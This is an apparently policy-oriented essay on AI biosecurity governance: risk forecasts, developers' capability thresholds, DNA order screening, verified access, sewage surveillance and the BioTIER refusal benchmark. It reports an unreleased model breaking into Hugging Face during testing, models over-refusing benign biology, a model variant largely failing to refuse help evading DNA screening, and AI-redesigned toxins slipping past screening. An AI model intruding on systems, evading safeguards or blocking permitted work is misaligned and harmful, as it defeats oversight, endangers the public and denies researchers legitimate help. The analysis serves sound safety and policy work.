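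These limits assume a constant rate of attacks. If a new model changed how many people could attack, the years before its release would be weak evidence of the new rate, and the count would have to start again. After one year without an attack, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual probability of an attack would be 95%, and after three such years it would still be 63%.

Counting attempts as well as successes provides more data, but not much. Righetti works from about two cases in 30 years in which someone with a STEM degree might have chosen an epidemic agent if one had been available. Even if that count is correct, the true average per 30 years could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. Police may also keep foiled plots secret. There have been about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti they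 thought more than ten people a year intended to use it.

Expert forecasts can't fill this gap. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of respondents put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. A year without a large outbreak would be consistent with nearly all of the forecasts, so it would do little to show which were accurate.

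### Which forecasts to plan around

Evaluators can use forecasts of test scores to decide when to prepare, provided that they plan for an early date and not just the median one. If forecasters give a 10% chance that a model will saturate a virology test within a year, and a replacement takes a year to write, it makes sense to start writing it now. Forecasts one or two model generations ahead are probably good enough for setting a budget. But as the virology milestone shows, a forecast that AI won't reach some level before 2030 doesn't justify skipping testing in 2027.

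Forecasts of usefulness are better for deciding what to measure than for replacing measurement. The respondents who expected only 11% of novices to succeed in 2030 may be right, but the trial would still need to be repeated. Similarly, the scarcity of data is a good reason to track new datasets, but it doesn't justify assuming that a tool released next year will be harmless.

Forecasts of attacks can't support a developer's claim that a model is safe. An estimate of 0.15% annual risk depends mostly on guesses about how many people want to cause an epidemic, and 30 years without such an attack is compatible with a 9% annual risk.

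These forecasts can still help someone decide whether to pay for protection, because that decision may not need an accurate number. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year in the main example at about $100 billion. If that estimate were right, a safeguard that cost $2 billion a year and prevented half of those deaths would be worth $50 billion a year. It would still be worth buying unless the estimate were more than 25 times too high.

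## Thresholds written before the model exists

Nobody can reliably forecast when an AI model will be able to guide a novice through making a virus, but a developer can promise today what it will do if a model gains that ability. This is called an if–then commitment. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer can define before any model reaches it. The "then" is a safeguard or restriction that the developer must apply once a model reaches the threshold.

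Setting thresholds in advance gives a developer time to prepare. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Setting thresholds early also makes self-deception harder, since a company that picks its threshold after seeing the results already knows what a strict one would require of it.

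*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from outside AI. In 2023, Panjabi learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If this was the start of a pandemic, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days. His team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would count as an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and did not wake the president. The same threshold would have worked for a new strain of influenza.

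### Outcomes and test scores

A developer could define a threshold as a test score, such as 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is precise and can be checked by anyone with the test. But if a developer had chosen this threshold in 2025, it would have exempted GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 58%, and covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about 61% in 2026. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability between the two. The threshold would also have missed a model that was bad at troubleshooting but could run a laboratory by itself.

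A threshold can describe an outcome, such as a novice making a known biological weapon with the model's help, instead of naming a test. The developer can then replace a saturated test without changing what it promised.

An outcome threshold can cover an ability that nobody can measure yet, because a company can write one without foreseeing how the ability will be tested. In April 2025, OpenAI's definition of Critical, its highest level, included a model that could be connected to equipment and make a biological threat without human intervention. Nineteen months later, OpenAI published results from Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory, which tests a harmless version of that ability.

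However, somebody still has to think of the outcome. OpenAI sets thresholds only where it can identify a causal path to severe harm and measure the relevant capabilities. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Areas that don't qualify can become research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. These criteria are sensible for deciding where to spend money, but a danger that nobody has identified can't meet them.

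Thresholds that describe an outcome are also less precise than numerical ones. OpenAI's threshold for novices requires "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's requires a model to help "significantly". Neither company gives a number. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the best estimate was that language models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Even if that estimate were exactly right, reasonable people could disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

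Developers also have to say what they are comparing the model with. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for its higher threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps standards from slipping gradually as models improve. If each new model made novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the last one did, no model would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but after ten models novices would be about six times as likely to succeed.

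A baseline with a fixed date gets harder to use over time. A trial in late 2026 can't give its control group the internet of 2021, because search engines now offer AI answers and many websites contain AI-written text. If the control group uses the current internet instead, the measured uplift would be smaller than the uplift the threshold describes, and a developer might conclude that its model was still below the threshold.

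### The thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's definitions below come from its 2025 framework. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used both levels to classify GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic's definitions come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | What the developer says it will do |
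|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Put security controls in place, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment make a regulated or new one without human intervention | Halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
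| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as its present AI Safety Level 3 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Developing and using a new weapon from start to finish | Extend those protections to more uses, and give policymakers advice on detection and response |

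The lower thresholds are very similar. Both are about people with some technical training but no special expertise, and about weapons that already exist.

The upper thresholds differ more than their positions in the table suggest. Laboratory automation might produce a model that could run an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated virus with no human help. That model would be Critical under OpenAI's definition, but it would not necessarily reach CB-2, because Anthropic reserves that threshold for new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. Anthropic would presumably place the model at CB-1, a level it thinks its models have already reached.

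Anthropic defines CB-2 in unusual detail. The definition describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, using a model that replaces specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. This helps an evaluator decide whom to recruit for a trial, but it doesn't specify how to recognise that the model has replaced a specialist. The trial also can't easily include the specialists themselves, because there are so few of them.

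The responses differ too. OpenAI's rule for Critical is to halt. Anthropic plans a milder response to CB-2 than it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer with such a model show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal it or reliably get around its safeguards, but says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

### From an outcome to a score

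Evaluators can't observe most of these outcomes directly, since they can't ask novices to make a weapon. They need a way to translate the described outcome into a result they can measure.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a level. If a model crosses one, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can declare that the model has reached the level or ask for slower and more detailed work, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the model crosses none, the committee can decide without further work that it is below the level. The final judgement is "holistic", so the committee can consider, for example, that a test was badly designed.

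Some judgement is unavoidable because tests can give conflicting results. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High on three tests out of four, so it would be rated High if any one test were enough, but not if all four were required. Neither rule is obviously right. If each test had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors were independent, the first rule would flag 34% of harmless models and the second about one in 10,000. But the second would miss any dangerous model that fell below the threshold on even one test. OpenAI kept the High rating, but a reader couldn't have worked out in advance that three out of four would be enough.

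Turner's extract from the GPT-6.2 system card shows that OpenAI had no indicative threshold for Sequitur's simulated laboratory. OpenAI had a description of an outcome that closely fits the test, and a result from the test, but it had not specified which results would indicate that outcome.

To connect them, OpenAI could first ask experienced laboratory scientists to attempt the same simulated task, to learn what score corresponds to competent work. It could then have a model carry out part of the task with real equipment and harmless organisms, and see how well the simulated score predicted real success. Finally, it could set the indicative threshold somewhat below the score at which real runs start to succeed, to leave a safety margin. Until OpenAI does something like this, any threshold it chose would be close to a guess, and admitting that it has none seems better than inventing one.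 But without a threshold, no score on this test could have triggered anything in November 2026.

As part of its preparation for Critical, OpenAI is also developing four representative scenarios to guide its analysis of threats and its choice of safeguards, according to a passage of the card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The scenarios should make it easier to identify which abilities would be dangerous in combination, but OpenAI can't use them to decide how high a score is too high unless it also measures how models perform in them.

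### When nobody can rule a threshold out

Evaluators will often be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a commitment also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Increasingly, when developers can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they have acted as if it has.

OpenAI did this in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with other software. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took the precaution of treating it as High. It later did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, according to that model's system card. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 on similar grounds.

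OpenAI applied the rule to cybersecurity in August 2026. Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level, so it paused any work on the model that didn't meet tighter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion, it would have tightened security several weeks later.

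An invented example illustrates the reasoning behind the rule. Suppose a developer releases five models two months apart, each at least as capable as the one before, and the chances that they are past a threshold are 2%, 6%, 20%, 60% and 97%. If the developer restricts any model with more than a 5% chance, it acts at the second model. If it waits until it is 95% sure, it acts at the fifth, six months later. By then there is a 60% chance that it has already released a dangerous model without the safeguards. But acting earlier causes more false alarms. Among the second, third and fourth models, the developer would restrict about two harmless ones on average.

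"Cannot rule out" depends on an unstated probability, like the 5% in this example. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to almost any model, since no finite set of tests can exclude every way of using one. A developer could move from 5% to 20% without changing the wording. It would be better to state the probability, even roughly.

Under this rule, a threshold also stops distinguishing between models once they saturate the tests that could have ruled out an ability, because every new model then gets the same rating. The shared rating can also hide a change in the evidence. OpenAI rated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High, but ChatGPT agent's rating was a precaution, while OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's test results met the threshold.

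Anthropic ran into this problem with a threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

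Comparing a new model with a named older one is much easier than deciding whether it can do the work of a researcher. But a threshold like "more capable than Opus 4.5", like any general capability measure, could miss a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at virology.

A precautionary rule works only if the developer suspects the models that turn out to be dangerous. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all models at least as capable as one called Sol, which takes roughly 20% more computing. The incident did not involve biology, but a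 biological safeguard that is applied only after an alarming test result could fail in the same way.

### Flexibility and discretion

Developers can make a threshold more durable by defining it in terms of outcomes, judging holistically whether a model meets it, and revising it as knowledge improves. These choices also give them more room to decide that the threshold doesn't apply. The main objection to the whole approach is that a threshold may not restrain developers if they can settle its meaning later.

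The people who apply the thresholds also stand to lose from a strict reading of them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both companies have internal critics and publish a good deal about their reasoning, but neither gives an outsider a veto.

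A developer can also change the threshold itself. In May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a substantive change, because a model that saves an expert team months of work without replacing anyone might well have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

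The new wording may still be better. If a shortage of specialists is what stops people from developing new weapons, a model that can replace specialists is more worrying than one that speeds up teams that already have them. But the change took effect only weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company has since judged its strongest models against the new text. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the definition in order to pass. It could remove that suspicion by judging models already in training under both versions and publishing both results.

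Some promises also depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but that under its revised framework it would release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The framework's text is a little stricter, allowing OpenAI to lower its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

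Even so, the second of those conditions gets easier to satisfy as the world gets more dangerous. If a rival has released, without safeguards, a model that helps novices make weapons, one more such model adds less risk than the first did. Two developers reasoning this way could each gradually lower their standards in response to the other without breaking their own rules.

### Why the developers revised their rules

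OpenAI and Anthropic both call their policies living documents. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Several of the reasons it gives for the revisions are lessons about writing rules for models that don't yet exist.

The first version was much more specific. Under it, evaluators were supposed to spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, between a passing model and the danger threshold. Anthropic had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so it would retest before the buffer ran out. In practice, nobody knew how to design a test with a sixfold buffer. Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that some others had left out basic elicitation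 techniques. One round of testing had finished three days late because the team wanted better elicitation.

In October 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Five months later it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one.

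These reasons are largely convincing about the tests, since a set of virology questions that a board approved in 2024 would have been nearly useless by 2026. They are less convincing about the promises around the tests. Nobody could calculate a sixfold buffer, which is a reason to choose a rougher margin and defend it publicly, but not obviously a reason to state no margin.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The largest change was to the "then" half of the commitment. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

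Anthropic argues that risk depends on all developers together. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one of several equally advanced developers would prevent only the harm done with that developer's models, and a determined attacker could use another. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. A firm promise by one company also gives other companies and lawmakers an example to follow.

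The remaining promise to delay is narrow. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. But "highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automating AI research, so reaching CB-2 would not by itself trigger either commitment. Clear evidence of a lead may also be rare when the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI score about the same on Epoch AI's index, as they did in November 2026. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, but it does not commit to doing so.

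In exchange, the policy provides for more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering threats, test results, safeguards and the remaining risk. It must say so if it considers the risk high in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The scheduled reports are a useful form of reassessment because they come out even if no test has raised a concern.

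OpenAI said it rewrote its framework in August 2026 because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, Constantin reports. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and the company had expected to update the framework before it reached that point. In cybersecurity, Astra arrived while the update was still in progress. Developers who leave the details of a commitment until they are needed are relying on having time to work them out.

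By November, OpenAI was relying more on safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work.

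Both companies have thus moved from promising particular actions at particular scores towards promising to make a good argument. In such an argument, they can account for abilities they never imagined when they wrote the threshold. But Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment, and concludes that outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

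### Reviews and triggers from outside

Lawmakers have so far mostly required developers to have rules and revisit them, without saying what the rules should be. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer can still loosen a biological threshold in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

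The European Union's Code of Practice goes further on models that don't exist yet. It requires signatories to define tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and to estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They must also assess at least once a year whether their framework is still adequate. The forecasts could be very useful to an evaluator who needs a year to write a test or organise a laboratory trial. But the Code leaves the most important definition, that of the tiers themselves, to each developer.

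OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the law's compute thresholds. This separation makes sense because it allows internal rules to be stricter than legal ones. It also means that High and Critical remain OpenAI's own terms, which it can redefine.

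Outside reviewers could limit a developer's discretion more directly. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers see a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and publish their disagreements. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But a review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party check, but this covers only whether it followed its own procedures, so a company could pass every year with a threshold that was far too high.

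Panjabi wants triggers agreed publicly before a crisis, each tied to an action. He criticises the voluntary accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed in autumn 2026 because it largely leaves the companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposes watching for three events. The first is evidence that somebody without advanced expertise has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. The second is an order to a DNA supplier or automated laboratory for a worrying sequence that AI designed. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work.

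These three do not depend on a particular model or test. They all concern the step from information to physical work, where evidence on novices suggests that many people still fail. An AI model answering a dangerous question is deliberately not on the list.

The actions are less satisfactory as responses. Panjabi asks for independent red-teaming before release in response to the first event, watermarks and tracing tools in biological design software in response to the second, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and laboratories in response to the third. A government would need most of these already in place to notice that the event had happened. Without tracing tools, for example, a supplier may have no way of knowing that AI designed the sequence in an order. The actions are better understood as things to build now, which leaves open what to do when one of the events occurs.

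The wording also needs the kind of detail that made his influenza trigger work. In 2023 his team could compare emergency-room data with earlier years. For "substantially reduced", somebody would have to measure how many novices succeed in a laboratory without AI, repeat the measurement with novices using new models, and state in advance how large an increase would count.

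## Safeguards that work against unforeseen capabilities

A developer that promises to apply safeguards when a model crosses a threshold needs safeguards that will work on that model. Their designers usually have to guess what the danger will look like, but some safeguards require much less guessing.

Designers of a filter that blocks instructions for making a particular virus must know which instructions are dangerous. Designers of a system that screens synthetic DNA orders by what the DNA would do must know which biological functions are dangerous, but not which AI model produced the design. A company that offers a powerful model only to approved laboratories must judge which people and purposes are suspicious, but it doesn't have to predict everything the model could do for them. A health agency that looks for any infection spreading unusually fast doesn't need to know anything about its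 origin.

Safeguards that require less foresight tend to act later. A filter can end a dangerous conversation within seconds, while a health agency can detect an epidemic only after people are infected.

### Filters trained from written rules

To build the classifiers that protect models such as Fable, a developer can start by writing rules in ordinary language for what users may ask for, such as an explanation of how vaccines work, and what they may not, such as help with making a virus spread more easily. A language model then writes thousands of examples of both kinds, and the developer trains the classifier on them. The classifier checks users' messages and the model's replies, and can stop a reply partway through. Anthropic calls its version "constitutional classifiers", after the constitution that contains the rules.

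These rules are easy to revise. If biologists identify a new danger, the developer can add a paragraph to them, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model. It can also reuse much of the work for later models. SecureBio notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1.

People can only write rules about dangers they have recognised. A classifier may catch some requests that resemble forbidden ones, but developers should not rely on it to stop a kind of help that the rules don't describe. Developers can pay outsiders to look for gaps. OpenAI has a $50,000 bounty programme in which vetted applicants try to break its biological safeguards, according to Hindustan Times.

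Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Classifiers that read ordinary text may not help when the answer is a string of letters representing a protein. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein sequences were. Biological AI tools are even harder to protect this way, because they work with sequences and cannot detect what a user intends. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends filtering the inputs and outputs of these tools too. Such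 a filter would have to recognise dangerous sequences, a problem DNA suppliers already face.

### Screening DNA orders

A protein design exists only on a computer until someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order and refuse suspicious ones. These companies can run the same checks whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a biological AI tool or a textbook.

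Most screening has relied heavily on software that compares an order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and flags close matches. However, proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, so this method could miss a dangerous one. In a harmless example from Chan and colleagues, the protein-design tool ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

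Researchers at Microsoft found out how serious this weakness in DNA screening was while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. According to The Tech (2025), Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, worked with Bruce Wittmann and David Baker to redesign a known toxin using AI. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council saw the results at the workshop and advised the team not to distribute them.

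In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then tested the screening software on a larger scale, using openly available design tools. The software missed thousands of redesigned variants. The researchers worked with four suppliers to develop updates, which greatly improved detection, especially of variants more likely to work like the original protein. These variants matter most, although whether they work is only a prediction until someone makes them.

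This example is encouraging because researchers trying to help found the gap and software updates could narrow it. But the study came out two years after the first test, and design tools kept improving in the meantime. Chan and colleagues report that only some of the updated tools could detect the proteins, and that Wittmann's team expected to need stronger screening soon. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards still scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening software. IDT, which makes DNA to order, lists continuous testing against new AI-designed variants among the recommendations from this work.

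The updated software still starts from proteins already considered dangerous. It can recognise a disguised version of a known toxin, but probably not a protein that causes harm in a new way. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it judged such design to be well beyond the AI systems of the time.

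Screening by function would go further. Software would predict what a protein does, for instance from its shape, and flag any that seemed likely to act like a toxin, even if its sequence resembled nothing in the database. The software's designers would still need a list of harmful functions. Suppliers would still have to ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for, because the predictions would sometimes be wrong and vaccine developers often have good reasons to order parts of viruses and toxins.

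Similarity screening can get worse even if AI doesn't improve. Chan and colleagues explain that a match becomes less informative as scientists add more relatives of known pathogens to reference databases.

Better software also achieves little if some suppliers don't use it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Anthropic have urged the US government to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, but Hindustan Times reported in autumn 2026 that no such law had passed. Chan and colleagues also want screening built into the machines that make DNA in customers' own laboratories.

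### Checking the user

Developers can also run verified-access programmes, in which a scientist or organisation applies for a more permissive model and the developer checks their identity and purpose before granting access. The developer can then log how they use the model and withdraw access if something looks wrong. Anthropic began opening more of its models' biological abilities to vetted life-science professionals in September 2026.

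Limiting a model to approved users helps with unforeseen capabilities because the developer approves people rather than specific questions. If the model turns out to be good at something nobody tested, the public can't use it. But this only works if the developer restricts the right model, since anyone can use a dangerous ability that goes unnoticed in a model on general release. Access checks also don't work for models that people can download and modify.

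RAND's Steph Guerra compares verified access to AI models with the rules for human genome data, which let scientists do their research without exposing the data to misuse. In RAND's interview with her, she says the goal is to define precisely who counts as a legitimate user. That will be difficult because a strict rule, such as requiring a post at a well-known university, would exclude many good scientists at small companies or in poorer countries, while a looser rule would be easier to cheat. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that users had hidden which country they were in in the five misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. Someone employed at a legitimate laboratory could also pass every check and still misuse the model.

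Verified access can apply to data as well as models. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra suggests producing large new biological datasets to help cure diseases, while reserving the most dangerous datasets for legitimate scientists. This could limit biological AI tools that nobody has built yet, since their developers would need the data to train them. Axios points out that restricting public data could also slow science.

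### Detecting an outbreak without naming the pathogen

Metagenomic sequencing reads genetic material from everything in a sample, which might come from a patient or a sewer. An ordinary test for an infection detects only one pathogen or a few. A Covid test, for example, detects parts of the Covid virus, so it would probably come back negative for an unrelated new virus, however widely that virus had spread. With sequencing, analysts can look for relatives of known viruses and for unfamiliar sequences that become more common week after week. A sequence whose frequency keeps doubling deserves attention even if nobody knows what it is or whether an AI helped to design it.

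Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless bacteria, so finding a rare virus takes a lot of sequencing, but greater sensitivity gives earlier warning. Suppose the number of infected people doubles every three days. A system that detects the virus when one person in 1,000 is infected would give warning about ten days earlier than one that detects it only at one in 100, because a tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings. In a city of ten million, the warning would come at 10,000 infections instead of 100,000.

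Britain has started to build such systems. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list the National Health Service's use of metagenomics for rapid bedside detection among the successes of its biological security strategy. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* recommends monitoring sewage at UK airports for new pathogens.

Surveillance can't prevent the first infections, and it offers little protection against a toxin, which doesn't spread from person to person. An early warning is also useful only if someone can act on it. The War on the Rocks article argues that the cornerstone of defence against AI-enabled attacks is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, because today's tools can help people modify existing viruses but can't invent new ones from scratch. That argument could weaken as design tools improve, but faster vaccine development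 would help against both known and new viruses.

The UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. It will be an independent non-profit organisation and will begin by using AI to detect threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the companies' share comes as credits and model access, not cash. Credits could help scientists analyse samples or design vaccines, but they can't be used to pay people to collect the samples. A further £65 million of government money will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab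 amid rising threat concerns*.

### New models do not inherit old safeguards

Sewage monitoring works the same way after a company releases a new model. A model's refusals may work differently, because developers have to train them into each new model.

Safeguards can easily disappear from one model to the next. Earlier OpenAI models refused all requests for help with evading DNA screening, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. OpenAI corrected the new model after SecureBio reported the problem.

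The external classifiers would have protected ordinary customers anyway. The correction was still important because an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests get past the classifiers. If the model refuses 98% of those, 0.04% of all dangerous requests succeed. If it refuses only 2.1%, almost 2% succeed, about 49 times as many.

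Someone who tested only the complete product would have seen a perfect score and missed the problem. Evaluators therefore need to test the safeguards both individually and together for every new model.

### BioTIER and the cost of refusing

A model that refused everything would be safe and useless. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how SecureBio measures both dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

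- 249 prompts cover the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for general users.
- 149 prompts cover research with both good and dangerous uses. Models should refuse these for general users but could answer them for verified researchers.
- 144 prompts cover benign biology, including general questions about risky subjects. Models should answer these for everyone.

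The researchers gave each prompt to each model ten times. If a filter didn't block the reply, three other language models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. They didn't judge whether the answer was correct, so a useless answer to a dangerous question would still lower a model's score.

Among 52 models from ten developers, refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Models from the same developer also differed a lot. Several of Anthropic's larger models refused more than 90%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate but answered only 76.3% of the benign prompts, while most models answered over 98%.

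Developers can sometimes make a model refuse more hazardous prompts without harming its answers to benign ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to benign prompts hardly changed. Nearly all the later refusals came from an external filter, which suggests that Google added or tightened the filter after release.

A result published at launch can be out of date within weeks. SecureBio has run the benchmark regularly on a range of models since 6 October 2026. In early November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more benign prompts while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

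Even after the change, Opus 5.5 refused the equivalent of about 62 of the 144 benign prompts. The benchmark deliberately includes many prompts close to the boundary, so the model didn't necessarily refuse the same share of ordinary biology questions. Marshall and colleagues found that unnecessary refusals in earlier Claude models were concentrated near that boundary. A botanist might rarely notice them, while someone studying viruses or laboratory safety might run into them every day.

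Each BioTIER prompt is a single direct request, so a high refusal score doesn't show that a model would resist someone who kept trying. The experts also had to think of the topics, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would refuse to help with a danger they didn't foresee.

Strict refusals by one company's models also do little if another company's model will answer. The most permissive model in the study answered 95% of the hazardous prompts. The permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight, so their answers may have been less useful, but open-weight models are becoming more capable.

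### Combining safeguards

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August for combining safeguards, on the assumption that determined attackers can get past some of them. It focuses on preventing disasters at least ten times the scale of Covid-19, and its nine measures form four groups:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools.
- One expands the screening of customers and products to keep weapons materials from attackers.
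- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks, and attribution, which means working out who was responsible.

Different attackers call for different measures. Someone working alone may give up if they can't get materials or information. A state weapons programme can probably get both, so RAND puts more weight on convincing its leaders that an attack would fail or be traced back to them.

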